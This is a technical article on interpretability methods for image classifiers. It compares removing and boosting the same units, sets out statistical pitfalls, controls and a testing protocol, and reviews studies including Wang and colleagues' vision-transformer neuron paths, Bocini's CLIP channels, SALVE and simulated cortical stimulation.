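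When units are ranked by the size of their effect, only stripes and mane swap places between the tests, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.94. The top three units are the same in both tests, compared with an expected overlap of 1.5 by chance. Both measures ignore the direction of the effect, so they are high even though doubling the mane unit lowers the zebra logit by 1.8, which would reduce zebra predictions.

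If the signed values are ranked instead, the mane unit is second in A but last in B, and ρ falls to 0.43. The signs agree for 5 of the 6 units, but this count doesn't show that the exception is the unit with the largest amplification effect. With so few units, it is best to print the whole table. The same measures can be applied to published scores, such as the causal-impact scores that Bocini (2025) computed for neurons in CLIP.

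### Active units score high on both tests

Both tests change a highly active unit more than a weakly active one, so the sizes of A and B will be somewhat correlated even if the tests have nothing else in common.

Dormant units can greatly inflate the correlation. Suppose half the units in a layer are dormant, so that A = B = 0, and in the other half A and B are positive but unrelated to each other. The dormant units all tie for the bottom of both rankings, so the Spearman correlation over the whole layer is about 0.86, even though it is zero among the active units alone.

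Chen and colleagues had the same problem with weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, multiplying the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points, and multiplying the next tenth lowered it by 5. When they instead added the same amount to every weight, the drops were 45 and 15 points. They consider the additive results more comparable, because multiplication always changes large weights the most.

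A fair baseline is activation times gradient, which estimates A and B equally well to first order. Activation alone is too weak because it is never negative after a ReLU and so, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out, can't distinguish units that support a class from units that oppose it. If A and activation times gradient both correlate with B at 0.8, the removal test predicts the effect of boosting no better than the baseline, which needs only a single backward pass.

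The correlation between the two effects is easy to misread once the baseline has been subtracted from each. For a smooth response curve, the remainders are mainly the curvature term, which has opposite signs in A and B. A strong negative correlation is therefore normal and shows only that the units' responses are curved.

### Choosing units on one set of photos and testing them on another

A common design is to pick the units with the largest A and then check whether they also have a large B. Using the same photos for both steps will tend to overstate the agreement. A classifier always gives the same output for a given photo, so the randomness comes from the choice of photos. A unit that happens to be unusually active on the chosen photos will have a large A and a large B, and both will shrink on new photos.

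In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how large this kind of error can be. They first used all the data to select brain-scan locations that differed between experimental conditions, then split the data into training and test halves. A simple classifier identified the conditions with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they used separate data to select the locations, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the classifier still identified which kind of object people had seen, with about 75% accuracy, but not which task they were doing.

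*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of language models, uses the safer design, choosing units on 500 sentence pairs and testing them on another 500. It also reports how well two kinds of removal agree, which is a useful baseline for comparing removal with boosting. Across grammatical phenomena, the damage from zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.99 or more in most models, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, average activations were close to zero, so the two replacement values were nearly the same. In GPT-2 they often differed. Image classifiers may behave more like GPT-2, because channels after a ReLU have positive averages unless they never activate. If two removal tests correlate at only 0.54 in a network, a correlation of 0.5 between removal and boosting would not show that boosting is unusual.

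### Correcting for noise

Even when A and B are perfectly related, limited samples of photos make their measured correlation lower. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_A × r_B)

Here r_A is the reliability of A, the correlation its measured values would have with a second set measured on new photos, and r_B is the reliability of B. If the observed correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the estimated true correlation is 0.5/√(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.77.

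To estimate r_A, the experimenter randomly splits the photos into halves, measures A for every unit on each half, and correlates the two sets of values across units. Values from half the photos are noisier than values from all of them, so the experimenter uses the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the full-sample correlation from the half-sample correlation r. In this example, half-sample correlations of 0.43 and 0.54 become 0.60 and 0.70. Without that conversion, the corrected correlation would be 0.5/√(0.43 × 0.54) = 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* applies this procedure to recorded neurons, repeating the random split 500 times and reporting the median.

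The formula assumes that the errors in A and B are independent, which is false when both are measured on the same photos. One solution is to correlate A from one half of the photos with B from the other half, repeat this with the halves swapped, and divide the average of the two correlations by √(r_A × r_B), where r_A and r_B are the half-sample reliabilities. The Spearman–Brown step is then unnecessary because all the figures are based on half the photos.

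Removal effects can be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) removed part of the output of one attention head at a time in three language models. With 64 documents in each half, the split-half correlation of the effects was 0.80 in GPT-2 but 0.42 and 0.53 in the other two models. A geometric measure of the same heads reached 0.99 in all three. They treat effects with a reliability below 0.3 as unresolved, because a low correlation could then be entirely due to noise. Correcting for unreliability doesn't create a relationship where there is none. In one model, it changed a correlation only from −0.025 to −0.034.

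A corrected correlation is also less certain than it looks, because the reliabilities used to correct it are estimates. In an example from *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026), the 95% interval runs from 0.95 to 1 if the reliabilities are treated as exact, and from 0.84 to 1 if their uncertainty is included. The uncorrected correlation should always appear beside the corrected one.

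### Matched random controls

Removing or boosting almost any active unit changes the output somewhat, so without a matched random control, an effect can look much more specific than it is. This control applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen units with similar activity from the same layer. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the chosen units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%.

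In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of control in models that judge from speech whether someone is cognitively impaired. They compared each chosen set of neurons with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. In one model, removing the chosen set reversed 88% of the correct "healthy" judgments, while removing the random sets reversed 16% on average. The chosen neurons might have had larger effects only because they were more active, so they were also compared with controls matched on how often and how strongly the neurons were active. Six of the eight sets tested this way still had larger effects than their controls.

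Another way to control for activity is to compare units with similar activation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does this for features in language models. Removing features tied to a single word did more damage than removing matched controls, even in the least active quarter, but the difference was larger in the most active quarter.

The choice of which units to compare a unit with depends on the claim being tested. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares each feature with the 10 features closest in average activation, and separately with features whose removal changes the output by a similar total amount. Matching on total output change helps test whether a unit's effect is concentrated on one class. It can't show that the effect is unusually large, because the comparison units are chosen to have effects of similar size.

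Boosting needs its own controls. Zhao and colleagues also steered their models using the average activations of each class. The models' judgments shifted steadily as the steering strength increased, but no more than with random directions of the same length, so the only evidence that the neurons had a specific influence came from ablation.

The number of random control sets limits the strength of the statistical evidence. If a chosen set beats all 20 random sets, a rank-based test gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 4.8%. Reaching 1% requires at least 99 random sets.

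### A protocol for running both tests

1. Fix the site. Choose one layer and one exact point in it, such as after the ReLU, and use it for both tests. Run the modified code at λ = 1 and confirm that the outputs match those of the untouched network. Then scale one unit and confirm that only its activation changes at that point, since an indexing mistake can leave the λ = 1 check intact.
2. Choose the units. Test every unit in the layer if possible. Otherwise, settle the selection rule before seeing any results. Count dormant units separately, and compute correlations within one layer at a time.
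3. Divide the photos. Use one set to choose units and another to measure their effects, and split the second set into random halves to estimate reliability. Include photos from other classes and photos that the classifier finds difficult, so that boosting has room to change the answer.
4. Sweep λ. Measure the output at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and mark where activations leave their natural range. *H-Neurons* (2025) covers removal and boosting of language-model neurons in a single sweep from 0 to 3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, moved language-model neurons between their values on a true statement and a matching false one. Straight lines fitted to three settings predicted the settings in between with a median error of 9% of the response range, but the response levelled off when they pushed the neurons far beyond their values on the false statement. A similar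 check here is to fit a line at λ = 0, 1 and 2 and see how well it predicts 0.5 and 1.5.
5. Record several outputs. Save every class's logit, the margin between the top two classes, accuracy for each class and the number of false alarms. Zhao and colleagues counted an effect only if it appeared in both the average probability and the log-odds, which don't saturate.
6. Run the controls. Apply every value of λ to matched random units on the same photos.
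7. Report A and B separately, with their signs. Give sign agreement, the plot of B against A, Spearman correlation, top-k overlap with its chance level and the comparison across classes. Add the activation-times-gradient baseline and both reliabilities, and publish the values for each unit so that others can calculate different measures.

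## What happened when both tests were run on the same neurons?

Few experiments on image classifiers have removed and boosted the same neurons, and some of those that did merged the two results into one score. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. It set selected neurons to zero in one run, doubled them in another, and reported the change in accuracy for each.

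### Zeroing and doubling one neuron per layer

Wang and colleagues tested four networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos. ViT-B-16, ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-32 learned from labelled photos from the start, while MAE-B-16 first learned to fill in hidden parts of images and then to classify them. A neuron here is one hidden unit of the small network inside a transformer layer. Each layer has 3,072 neurons (4,096 in ViT-L-32). For each photo, the researchers picked one neuron in every layer to form a "path" of 12 neurons (24 in ViT-L-32) and changed the whole path at once.

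They compared three ways of picking the path. The simplest takes the most active neuron in each layer. Influence Pattern, an older method, follows gradients from the image through the layers. Their own method, Neuron Path, goes through the layers in order and adds whichever neuron most increases a joint score:

score = (sum of the neurons' activations) × ∫₀¹ (sum of the neurons' gradients) dα

Here α raises all the chosen neurons together from zero to their normal activations, and the gradients measure how fast the probability of the correct class changes with each neuron. The score equals the ablation effect A on that probability only when a single neuron is chosen. With several neurons, the formula multiplies every activation by every gradient, while the true effect multiplies each activation only by its own gradient. The average score in ViT-L-32 was 1.0086, which can't be a removal effect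 because a probability can't change by more than 1.

The actual interventions don't depend on this formula. In the table, A is the accuracy lost when the path is set to zero and B is the accuracy gained when it is doubled, both in percentage points.

| Neurons chosen by | Effect | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Path | A | 2.40 | 3.81 | 5.28 | 26.50 |
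| Neuron Path | B | 2.04 | 3.06 | 5.02 | 7.28 |
| Influence Pattern | A | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 15.67 |
| Influence Pattern | B | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 4.15 |
| Highest activation | A | −0.07 | 0.15 | −0.16 | 2.80 |
| Highest activation | B | −0.33 | −0.45 | −0.86 | −1.00 |

For the neurons that Neuron Path selected, the two tests agree in direction in all four networks and nearly agree in size in the first three, where B is 80% to 95% of A. This is expected mathematically, because a network with skip connections should respond almost linearly to small changes. In MAE-B-16, where removal does far more damage, B is only 27% of A. The results for Influence Pattern are similar, with B at 67% to 92% of A in the first three networks and 26% in MAE-B-16.

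Accuracy can't show why MAE-B-16 differs. Its response curve may flatten above normal activity, or the network may have had little room to improve. The layers involved could also matter. When Wang and colleagues looked for the five most influential single neurons on each photo, the distribution of those neurons across layers in MAE-B-16 was almost the opposite of that in ViT-B-16. Logits would help separate these explanations, but the study measured only accuracy and the probability of the correct class, both of which have a ceiling.

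Doubling the most active neurons lowered accuracy in every network, but removing them made almost no difference in three of the four. In the fourth, MAE-B-16, both interventions lowered accuracy, so A is positive and B is negative, as Dai and colleagues found for highly active neurons in BERT. An experimenter would therefore conclude that the tests disagree if they picked neurons by activation, but that they mostly agree if they used Neuron Path.

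Because the selection method uses each photo's correct label, nobody could use it to raise the accuracy of ViT-L-32 by 5 points on unlabelled photos. The label also makes a positive A likely, since the method looks for neurons whose normal activity supports the correct class. B is more informative because the score, like other path methods, only covers activity up to its normal level. But B was measured for sets of neurons on the same photos used to choose them, so it doesn't show that any one neuron has the same two effects on other photos. The study also has no random paths for comparison.

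The researchers also ran a preservation test, this time choosing neurons on 40 photos of each class and testing them on the other 10. When they kept five neurons per layer and set all the others in the small networks to zero, accuracy was 54.1% with the neurons chosen by the joint score and 53.2% with the most active ones. The two groups scored almost the same, even though they differ sharply under removal and doubling. Part of the reason could be that the attention layers and skip connections, which stayed intact, accounted for most of the accuracy. The label also helped accuracy again, because the researchers chose which neurons to keep based on the photo's true class.

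### Ten CLIP channels with one combined score

*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025), a master's thesis from EPFL and Harvard Medical School, applied the same two operations to single channels. It examined ten of the 2,560 channels in the last convolutional block of CLIP RN50x4, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a CNN. Each channel has a 9 × 9 grid of values. An attention layer pools the grids, and a linear layer turns the result into the 640 numbers that represent the image.

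Bocini multiplied one channel at a time by 0 and by 2 and measured how far this image vector moved. If E is the normal vector and E_λ is the vector with the channel scaled by λ, the shift and the causal impact are

Δ_λ = ‖E_λ − E‖ / ‖E‖

C = ½ × (average Δ₀ + average Δ₂)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and the averages run over about 30 photos of the channel's concept. The thesis reports a bounded version of C, 1 − e^(−C), so that scores stay below 1.

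Causal impact is one of four equally weighted scores averaged to give Bocini's InterpScore, which is meant to measure how interpretable a neuron is. Selectivity measures how cleanly a channel's activation separates photos of its concept from other photos. Robustness measures how well the activation survives noise, shuffled image tiles and adversarial changes. Human consistency is the share of strongly activating images, including synthetic ones made to maximize the channel's activation, in which people recognize the concept. The table omits selectivity because it was 0.999 or 1.000 for all ten channels.

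| Channel's concept | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion model | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Trump | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Fire | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Arabic alphabet | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Puppies | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |
| Raised hand | 0.177 | 0.234 | 0.840 | 0.563 |
| Droplets | 0.157 | 0.313 | 0.634 | 0.526 |
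| Sailboat | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 |
| Australia | 0.102 | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.436 |
| Mushrooms | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |

Converting the scores back to distances shows that removing or doubling the mushroom channel moved the image vector by an average of about 9% of its length, while the same changes to the fashion-model channel moved it by about 37%. Channels with practically identical selectivity can therefore differ fourfold in their effect on the output. It is unclear whether these effects are unusually large, because Bocini chose all ten channels for their selectivity and did not test randomly chosen ones.

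The scores can't show whether removal and doubling agree, because C averages the sizes of the two shifts, which hides differences in their size and direction. To compare them, a study would have to report the shift from removal (Δ₀) and the shift from doubling (Δ₂) separately, along with the angle between the step from E₀ to E and the step from E to E₂. If the response is linear, the two steps have the same length and direction.

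C can also include changes that don't affect CLIP's classifications. CLIP compares only the directions of vectors, so an intervention that lengthened the image vector by 20% without changing its direction would add 0.2 to the shift but change no classification.

A figure in the thesis offers a glimpse of the separate effects. It shows the length of the image vector for three example images as the sailboat channel is scaled by 0, 2, 10 and 100. The labels appear to give the change in length as a multiple of the original length:

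| Scale factor λ | Change in the vector's length |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 to −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.1 |
| 10 | +1.5 to +1.9 |
| 100 | +35.8 to +44.7 |

Removing the channel shortens the vector about as much as doubling the channel lengthens it, as expected from a linear response. At higher values of λ, the response gets steeper. The sailboat channel's score corresponds to an average shift of about 0.146 times the vector's original length per step of λ. If the response were linear, the 99 steps from λ = 1 to λ = 100 would move the vector by about 14.5 times its original length, and its length could not grow by more than that. It grew by at least 35.8 times its original length. The attention layer may be the cause, because it could give more weight to the positions where the boosted channel is strongest. An experimenter who tested only λ = 100 would greatly overestimate the channel's influence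 at normal activity.

Some of the thesis's numbers conflict. The caption of its main table describes the Arabic channel as having "perfect selectivity but zero causality", but the table lists the channel's causal impact as 0.207, the fourth highest of the ten. The table is probably right, because the channel's InterpScore of 0.484 is the average of its four scores only if causal impact is 0.207. Bocini also reports a trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but the ten published pairs of scores give a correlation of about 0.02.

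The intervention looks more reliable than the way its results were summarized. Before measuring a channel, Bocini ran the modified part of the network at λ = 1 and required the result to match the original to within one millionth. Two runs with different random seeds gave causal-impact scores that differed by 0.006 on average. The code is public, and saving Δ₀ and Δ₂ before averaging them would provide the missing comparison for these ten channels.

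### Suppressing and enhancing features in the last layer

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) reports suppression and enhancement separately, but for sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. The main experiments use a ResNet-18 that classifies Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, such as churches and golf balls. Flovik trained the autoencoder on the network's 512 pooled channels. The main feature for a class is the one whose average over that class's photos is largest in absolute value.

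Many steering methods change activations while the network runs. SALVE permanently changes the weights of the final layer:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 ± α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from pooled channel j to the logit of class i, cⱼ is how strongly the feature is written into channel j, and α is the strength of the edit. A plus sign enhances the feature and a minus sign suppresses it.

The formula multiplies all the weights that leave channel j by the same factor, which has the same effect on the logits as multiplying the channel's pooled activation by that factor. So SALVE in effect scales many ordinary channels at once, each with its own λ. It scales everything a channel carries, including information unrelated to the feature. Because the formula uses the size of cⱼ without its sign, enhancing a feature also boosts channels that the feature normally lowers.

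Since the final layer is linear, weak edits in the two directions must shift every logit by equal and opposite amounts. For class i, the shift is ±αRᵢ, where

Rᵢ = Σ |cⱼ| wᵢⱼ xⱼ

and xⱼ is the pooled activation of channel j. This symmetry ends when α|cⱼ| exceeds 1 for some channel. Suppression can't push a channel's factor below zero, but enhancement has no such limit. For example, suppose a logit comes from two channels that contribute 4 and 2, with |c| = 0.5 and 0.25.

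| Edit strength α | Logit after suppression | Normal logit | Logit after enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 16 |

Suppression and enhancement mirror each other up to α = 2. At α = 4, suppression has removed everything it can, while enhancement has added 10. Enhancement would look stronger in a comparison at high α only because suppression has reached its limit.

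Flovik uses the same formula to measure how much a class depends on a feature. The critical suppression threshold is the smallest α at which the class's logit, without its constant offset, falls to zero. For weak edits it is approximately zᵢ/Rᵢ, where zᵢ is the normal logit without the offset. In the example, R = 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5, so the estimate is 6/2.5 = 2.4. The true threshold is 4, because the first channel is off at α = 2 and can't lower the logit further.

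In ResNet-18 this estimate came close to thresholds that Flovik calculated without the approximation, but in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 it was much too low. The limit at zero can make the logit's response to α nonlinear, and Flovik found that a large share of ViT-B/16's channels had passed that limit by the time the logit reached zero. Flovik suggests that the transformer's more curved internal representations may also contribute to the difference. However, the edit doesn't change the activations that reach the final layer, so curvature in earlier layers can't make the response nonlinear.

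The prediction usually changes before α reaches the critical threshold, as soon as another class has a higher logit. Flovik therefore also records the α at which accuracy on the class drops to 50%. This value matched the critical threshold well in ResNet-18 but less well in ViT-B/16.

### What happened to churches, golf balls and petrol pumps

Suppressing the main church feature lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. Enhancing the main golf-ball feature left accuracy on golf balls unchanged, near 100%. The two results concern different features, and accuracy on golf balls had almost no room to rise, so they don't show that suppression has a stronger effect than enhancement.

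Enhancement did have an effect on one ambiguous photo, which contains both a church and a golf ball. The original network classified it as a church. Suppressing the church feature changed the answer to golf ball, and so did enhancing the golf-ball feature. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, so lowering the church logit or raising the golf-ball logit can produce the same change.

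In one case, Flovik ran both tests on the same feature, "tower", which responds to churches and to petrol pumps shaped like columns. Accuracy on petrol pumps fell when the feature was suppressed and rose when it was enhanced. Suppression barely affected accuracy on churches, which Flovik attributes to other features that also identify them, such as stained glass and steeples. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly under suppression and fell slightly under enhancement.

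The two tests therefore agree in direction for petrol pumps and chain saws. Much of this agreement follows from the linear layer's equal and opposite shifts. The experiment also shows that petrol pumps, unlike most churches, were close enough to a decision boundary for those shifts to change the classifier's answer.

Flovik interprets the chain-saw result as a sign that the tower feature inhibits that class. Competition between classes could explain it equally well. If enhancement raises the petrol-pump logit, that logit may exceed the chain-saw logit on a few photos, even if the chain-saw logit hasn't changed. Comparing the chain-saw logit before and after enhancement would show which explanation is right.

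Stronger suppression is sometimes less effective. In some ResNet-18 models trained with different settings, accuracy on a class fell at first and then partly recovered at higher α. The formula allows this because a channel can also lower a class's logit. Suppose one channel adds 4 to a logit with |c| = 0.5, and another subtracts 3 with |c| = 0.25. The logit is normally 1 and falls to −1.5 at α = 2, where the helpful channel is off. At α = 4 the harmful channel is off too, and the logit rises to 0. Changes in the logits of competing classes can have a similar effect on accuracy.

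The effect of suppression also depended on the number of photos per training step. Networks trained on 8 to 16 photos at a time lost almost all accuracy on any class whose main feature Flovik suppressed, while with 64 to 128 photos at a time, only some classes could be fully suppressed. By contrast, ten autoencoders with different random starting points gave nearly identical suppression curves for the church class, although they had learned different sets of features.

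Flovik also compared SALVE with activation steering, which subtracts the feature's direction from the activations instead of scaling weights. Both methods removed the church class with few side effects. On CIFAR-100, where features overlap more between classes, both suppressed the aquarium-fish class, but strong edits also damaged other classes. These comparisons, like the experiments on ViT-B/16, tested only suppression.

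### Changing individual weights

Chen and colleagues also remove neurons and change them in other ways, but they use "neuron" to mean a single weight. A convolutional filter that covers 3 × 3 positions in 64 input channels has 576 weights, so setting one to zero leaves the other 575 unchanged. An unimportant weight can belong to an important channel, so the results can't be converted into A and B for whole units.

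They found an overlap of slightly more than 25% between large weights and important ones, but they did not rank individual weights by the effect of increasing them, so this isn't a comparison of removal with boosting either.

Their perturbation experiments come closer to a boosting test. They sorted all the weights by size, divided them into tenths and changed a whole tenth at once. The table gives the drop in accuracy for the tenth with the largest weights, followed in brackets by the drop for a random tenth.

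| Operation | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 45.2 (6.3) | 32.9 (10.7) | 33.8 (7.6) | 36.2 (4.3) |
| Subtract | 38.4 (7.4) | 15.7 (2.4) | 39.5 (4.9) | 40.4 (4.5) |
| Multiply | 74.4 (5.1) | 63.0 (3.4) | 66.6 (3.4) | 64.0 (4.6) |
| Divide | 79.3 (3.3) | 72.4 (2.5) | 71.9 (3.9) | 55.6 (4.5) |

These losses are probably percentages of the original accuracy, although Chen and colleagues describe them as percentage points. Their heat maps show accuracies of at most about 40% on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photos in 100 classes, so a loss of 72 points there is impossible. On CIFAR-10, a loss of 79 points from about 80% would leave the network far below the 10% that guessing achieves.

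Multiplying and dividing change the weights in opposite directions, yet both badly damage the network. If accuracy is the output, A is positive and B is negative. This fits the earlier argument that training adjusts the strength of each connection until changes in either direction tend to increase the error. The sizes of the two losses can't be compared, because the researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each row and dataset.

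This result looks like the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found, where doubling the selected neurons improved accuracy. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues selected new neurons for each photo to support its correct class, while this study increased the same tenth of all the weights for every photo. Those weights serve every class, so increasing them strengthens wrong answers along with right ones.

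Adding and subtracting are harder to relate to boosting, because adding the same positive amount to every weight strengthens the positive weights but weakens the negative ones.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them at zero and retrained the rest of the network for 20 passes through the training photos. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets recovered from losing any tenth except the largest, after which their accuracy stayed near chance. When the researchers divided the largest tenth more finely, the lasting damage came mainly from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. They caution that removing the largest weights also takes away much of the network's capacity, so the failure to recover doesn't prove that those weights were irreplaceable.

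### Simulating stimulation and suppression in the visual cortex

*Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions* (Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) simulated versions of both tests, stimulation and suppression, in image-processing neural networks that model the brain's visual system. The simulations targeted the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of that system that helps primates recognize objects.

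An electrode or a drug injection affects a patch of brain tissue rather than a single neuron, so simulating either one requires a model that specifies which neurons are neighbours. The researchers used "topographic" networks, which arrange their units on a flat sheet. These networks are trained both to classify images and to have nearby units respond to similar images. As a result, units that prefer faces, for example, form clusters, as face-preferring neurons do in monkeys.

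Schrimpf and colleagues then wrote a separate module for each kind of intervention. One raises activity around a simulated electrode. Two others lower activity, one simulating optogenetic suppression with light and the other simulating the effect of the drug muscimol around an injection site. The team set the modules' parameters using measurements of how each intervention changes neural activity, and did not fit them to any behaviour.

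The topographic model reproduced the main finding in all five tests, which came from four studies of monkeys. The suppression tests involved judging whether a face was male or female and recognizing objects. The stimulation tests involved telling faces from other objects and telling one face from another. A control model with randomly arranged units reproduced only one of the five findings under the same kinds of intervention. This suggests that the effect depends on changing units with similar preferences at the same time.

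These tests check only whether the model reproduces the broad pattern. They also use stimulation and suppression in different tasks, so they don't show whether the patches that matter most when suppressed also matter most when stimulated. Researchers could easily test this in the model, because a simulation can apply both interventions to the same patch on the same image.

Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tested such a model's predictions about stimulation in two monkeys. They matched electrodes in each monkey's IT cortex to positions on the model's sheet, using responses to 4,000 images. Then they used the model to find combinations of electrodes and images where stimulation should have a strong effect. In each trial, a monkey saw an image and chose which of two alternatives looked more like it. The current was on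 in some trials and off in others.

The simulated boost adds activity instead of multiplying it. The added activity decreases with distance from the electrode and increases with the pulse rate, up to a limit of 200 spikes per second that keeps it from becoming unrealistically high.

Across stimulation sites, the model's predicted shifts in the monkeys' choices correlated with the observed shifts at 0.53, but the predictions tended to be too large. In a second experiment, with one monkey, stimulation moved choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043). So a boosting test in a network can partly predict the effect of boosting in a brain. The experiment compared stimulation with no stimulation, so it did not test suppression at the same sites.

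### Which studies report both effects?

None of these studies gives separate removal and boosting results for individual neurons in an image classifier. Wang and colleagues come closest, reporting separate results for small groups of neurons. Bocini tested single channels but published only the combined score.

| Study | Model | What changes | Operations | Output | Are the two effects separate? |
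|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four vision transformers | One hidden neuron per layer, chosen for each photo | Multiply by 0 and 2 | Accuracy, probability of the correct class | Yes, for each group of neurons |
| Bocini | CLIP RN50x4 | One channel at a time | Multiply by 0 and 2 | Shift of the image vector | No, averaged without signs |
| Flovik | ResNet-18; ViT-B/16 for suppression only | Sparse features, through the final layer's weights | Scale down (to zero at most) and scale up | Accuracy for each class | Yes, but on the same feature only for "tower" |
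| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | Individual weights, or a tenth of all weights | Set to zero; add, subtract, multiply, divide | Accuracy | Yes, but not for whole neurons |
| Schrimpf and colleagues | Topographic vision model | Patches of neighbouring units | Simulated stimulation and suppression | Simulated choices | Yes, but in different tasks |
| Mehrer and colleagues | Topographic ResNet-18 and two monkeys | Patches around an electrode | Stimulation | Choices between two images | Stimulation only |

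## What does it mean when the two tests disagree?

If the two tests disagree for a unit, its response curve bends, but very different circuits can produce the same bend. Telling these circuits apart takes further experiments, which depend on whether only removal changes the output, only boosting does, both make it worse, or neither has an effect. Before running them, the experimenter should check that the difference is larger than the noise and that both tests used the same photos, output and step size.

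### Only removal matters

Suppose removing the stripes channel lowers a zebra score from 8 to 4, but doubling the channel leaves the score at 8. If the score is an accuracy or a probability, it may have had no room to rise, and measuring the logit margin will reveal the missing gain. If the margin doesn't rise either, the cause lies inside the network:

- Saturation: the later layers already have all the stripe signal they can use.
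- A missing partner: extra stripe signal counts only if another channel, such as one for horse shapes, rises with it.
- An unnatural zero: the channel is active on every photo, so setting it to zero creates a state that never occurred in training, and that state does the damage.

These invented scores show how the three causes differ.

| Cause | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Channel and partner both doubled | Channel at its lowest natural value |
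|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Missing partner | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Unnatural zero | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A λ sweep can't distinguish saturation from an unnatural zero, because the scores are the same at every λ. Replacing zero with a low value from the channel's natural range, such as its 1st percentile over many photos, can. The damage remains for a stripes channel, which falls to zero on photos without stripes, but disappears for a channel that never falls to zero.

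Saturation and a missing partner can also look the same in the sweep. If the partner is the weaker of the two channels, the curve flattens before λ = 1, as it does under saturation. Doubling both channels is the more reliable test, but the experimenter first has to guess which channel is the partner.

Saturation also depends on the photo. If a tree hides half the zebra, the later layers may still respond to more stripe signal, and doubling the channel should then raise the score. In that case, the original photos were too easy to reveal the effect of boosting.

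### Only boosting matters

If removing a unit has no effect but boosting it has a large one, the unit may have been dormant. This explanation is possible only if the experimenter boosted the unit by adding activity or fixing it at a high value, because multiplying a dormant unit's zero activation leaves it at zero.

If boosting an active unit changes the output but removing it does not, another unit may be backing it up, or its normal activity may be too weak to pass a threshold in a later layer. Removing both units together exposes the backup. With 512 channels, each channel has 511 possible partners, so it makes sense to start with those whose activations rise and fall with it across photos. To test for a threshold, the experimenter can repeat the removal on photos where the unit is naturally more active. If its activity passes the threshold there, removing it will lower the output.

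The boost may also have pushed the unit to an unnaturally high activation. To check, the experimenter can repeat the boost while capping the activation at, for example, the unit's 99.9th percentile over a large photo collection. If the effect disappears, the unit has that influence only at levels the collection almost never produces. This is a good reason to distrust the effect, although some images might still produce it.

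### Both do harm

Averaging over classes can make A positive and B negative. Suppose a classifier recognizes 95 of 100 zebras and 95 of 100 horses, and the experimenter removes the stripes channel in one test and doubles it in the other.

| Photos | Removed | Normal | Doubled | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 70% | 95% | 97% | 25 | 2 |
| Horses | 97% | 95% | 60% | −2 | −35 |
| All | 83.5% | 95% | 78.5% | 11.5 | −16.5 |

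Within each class, the two tests agree on the direction of the channel's effect. The channel helps the classifier recognize zebras and makes it worse at recognizing horses, and the tests appear to disagree only in overall accuracy.

If the pattern persists within a class, training may have set the unit's strength close to its best value. The loss then rises roughly with the square of the distance from λ = 1. If doubling the unit's strength raises the loss by 0.5, a 10% boost should raise it by only about 0.005. Scaling the unit up and down in steps of 10% can test this.

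A circuit can also respond to a particular level of activity, and this takes only two ReLUs. The function ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. If a unit feeding this circuit has a normal activation of 1 on a photo, then A = 1 and B = −1 for that photo. Changing the activation by 10% in either direction lowers the output by 10% of its peak, so small steps also distinguish a sharp peak from a smooth one.

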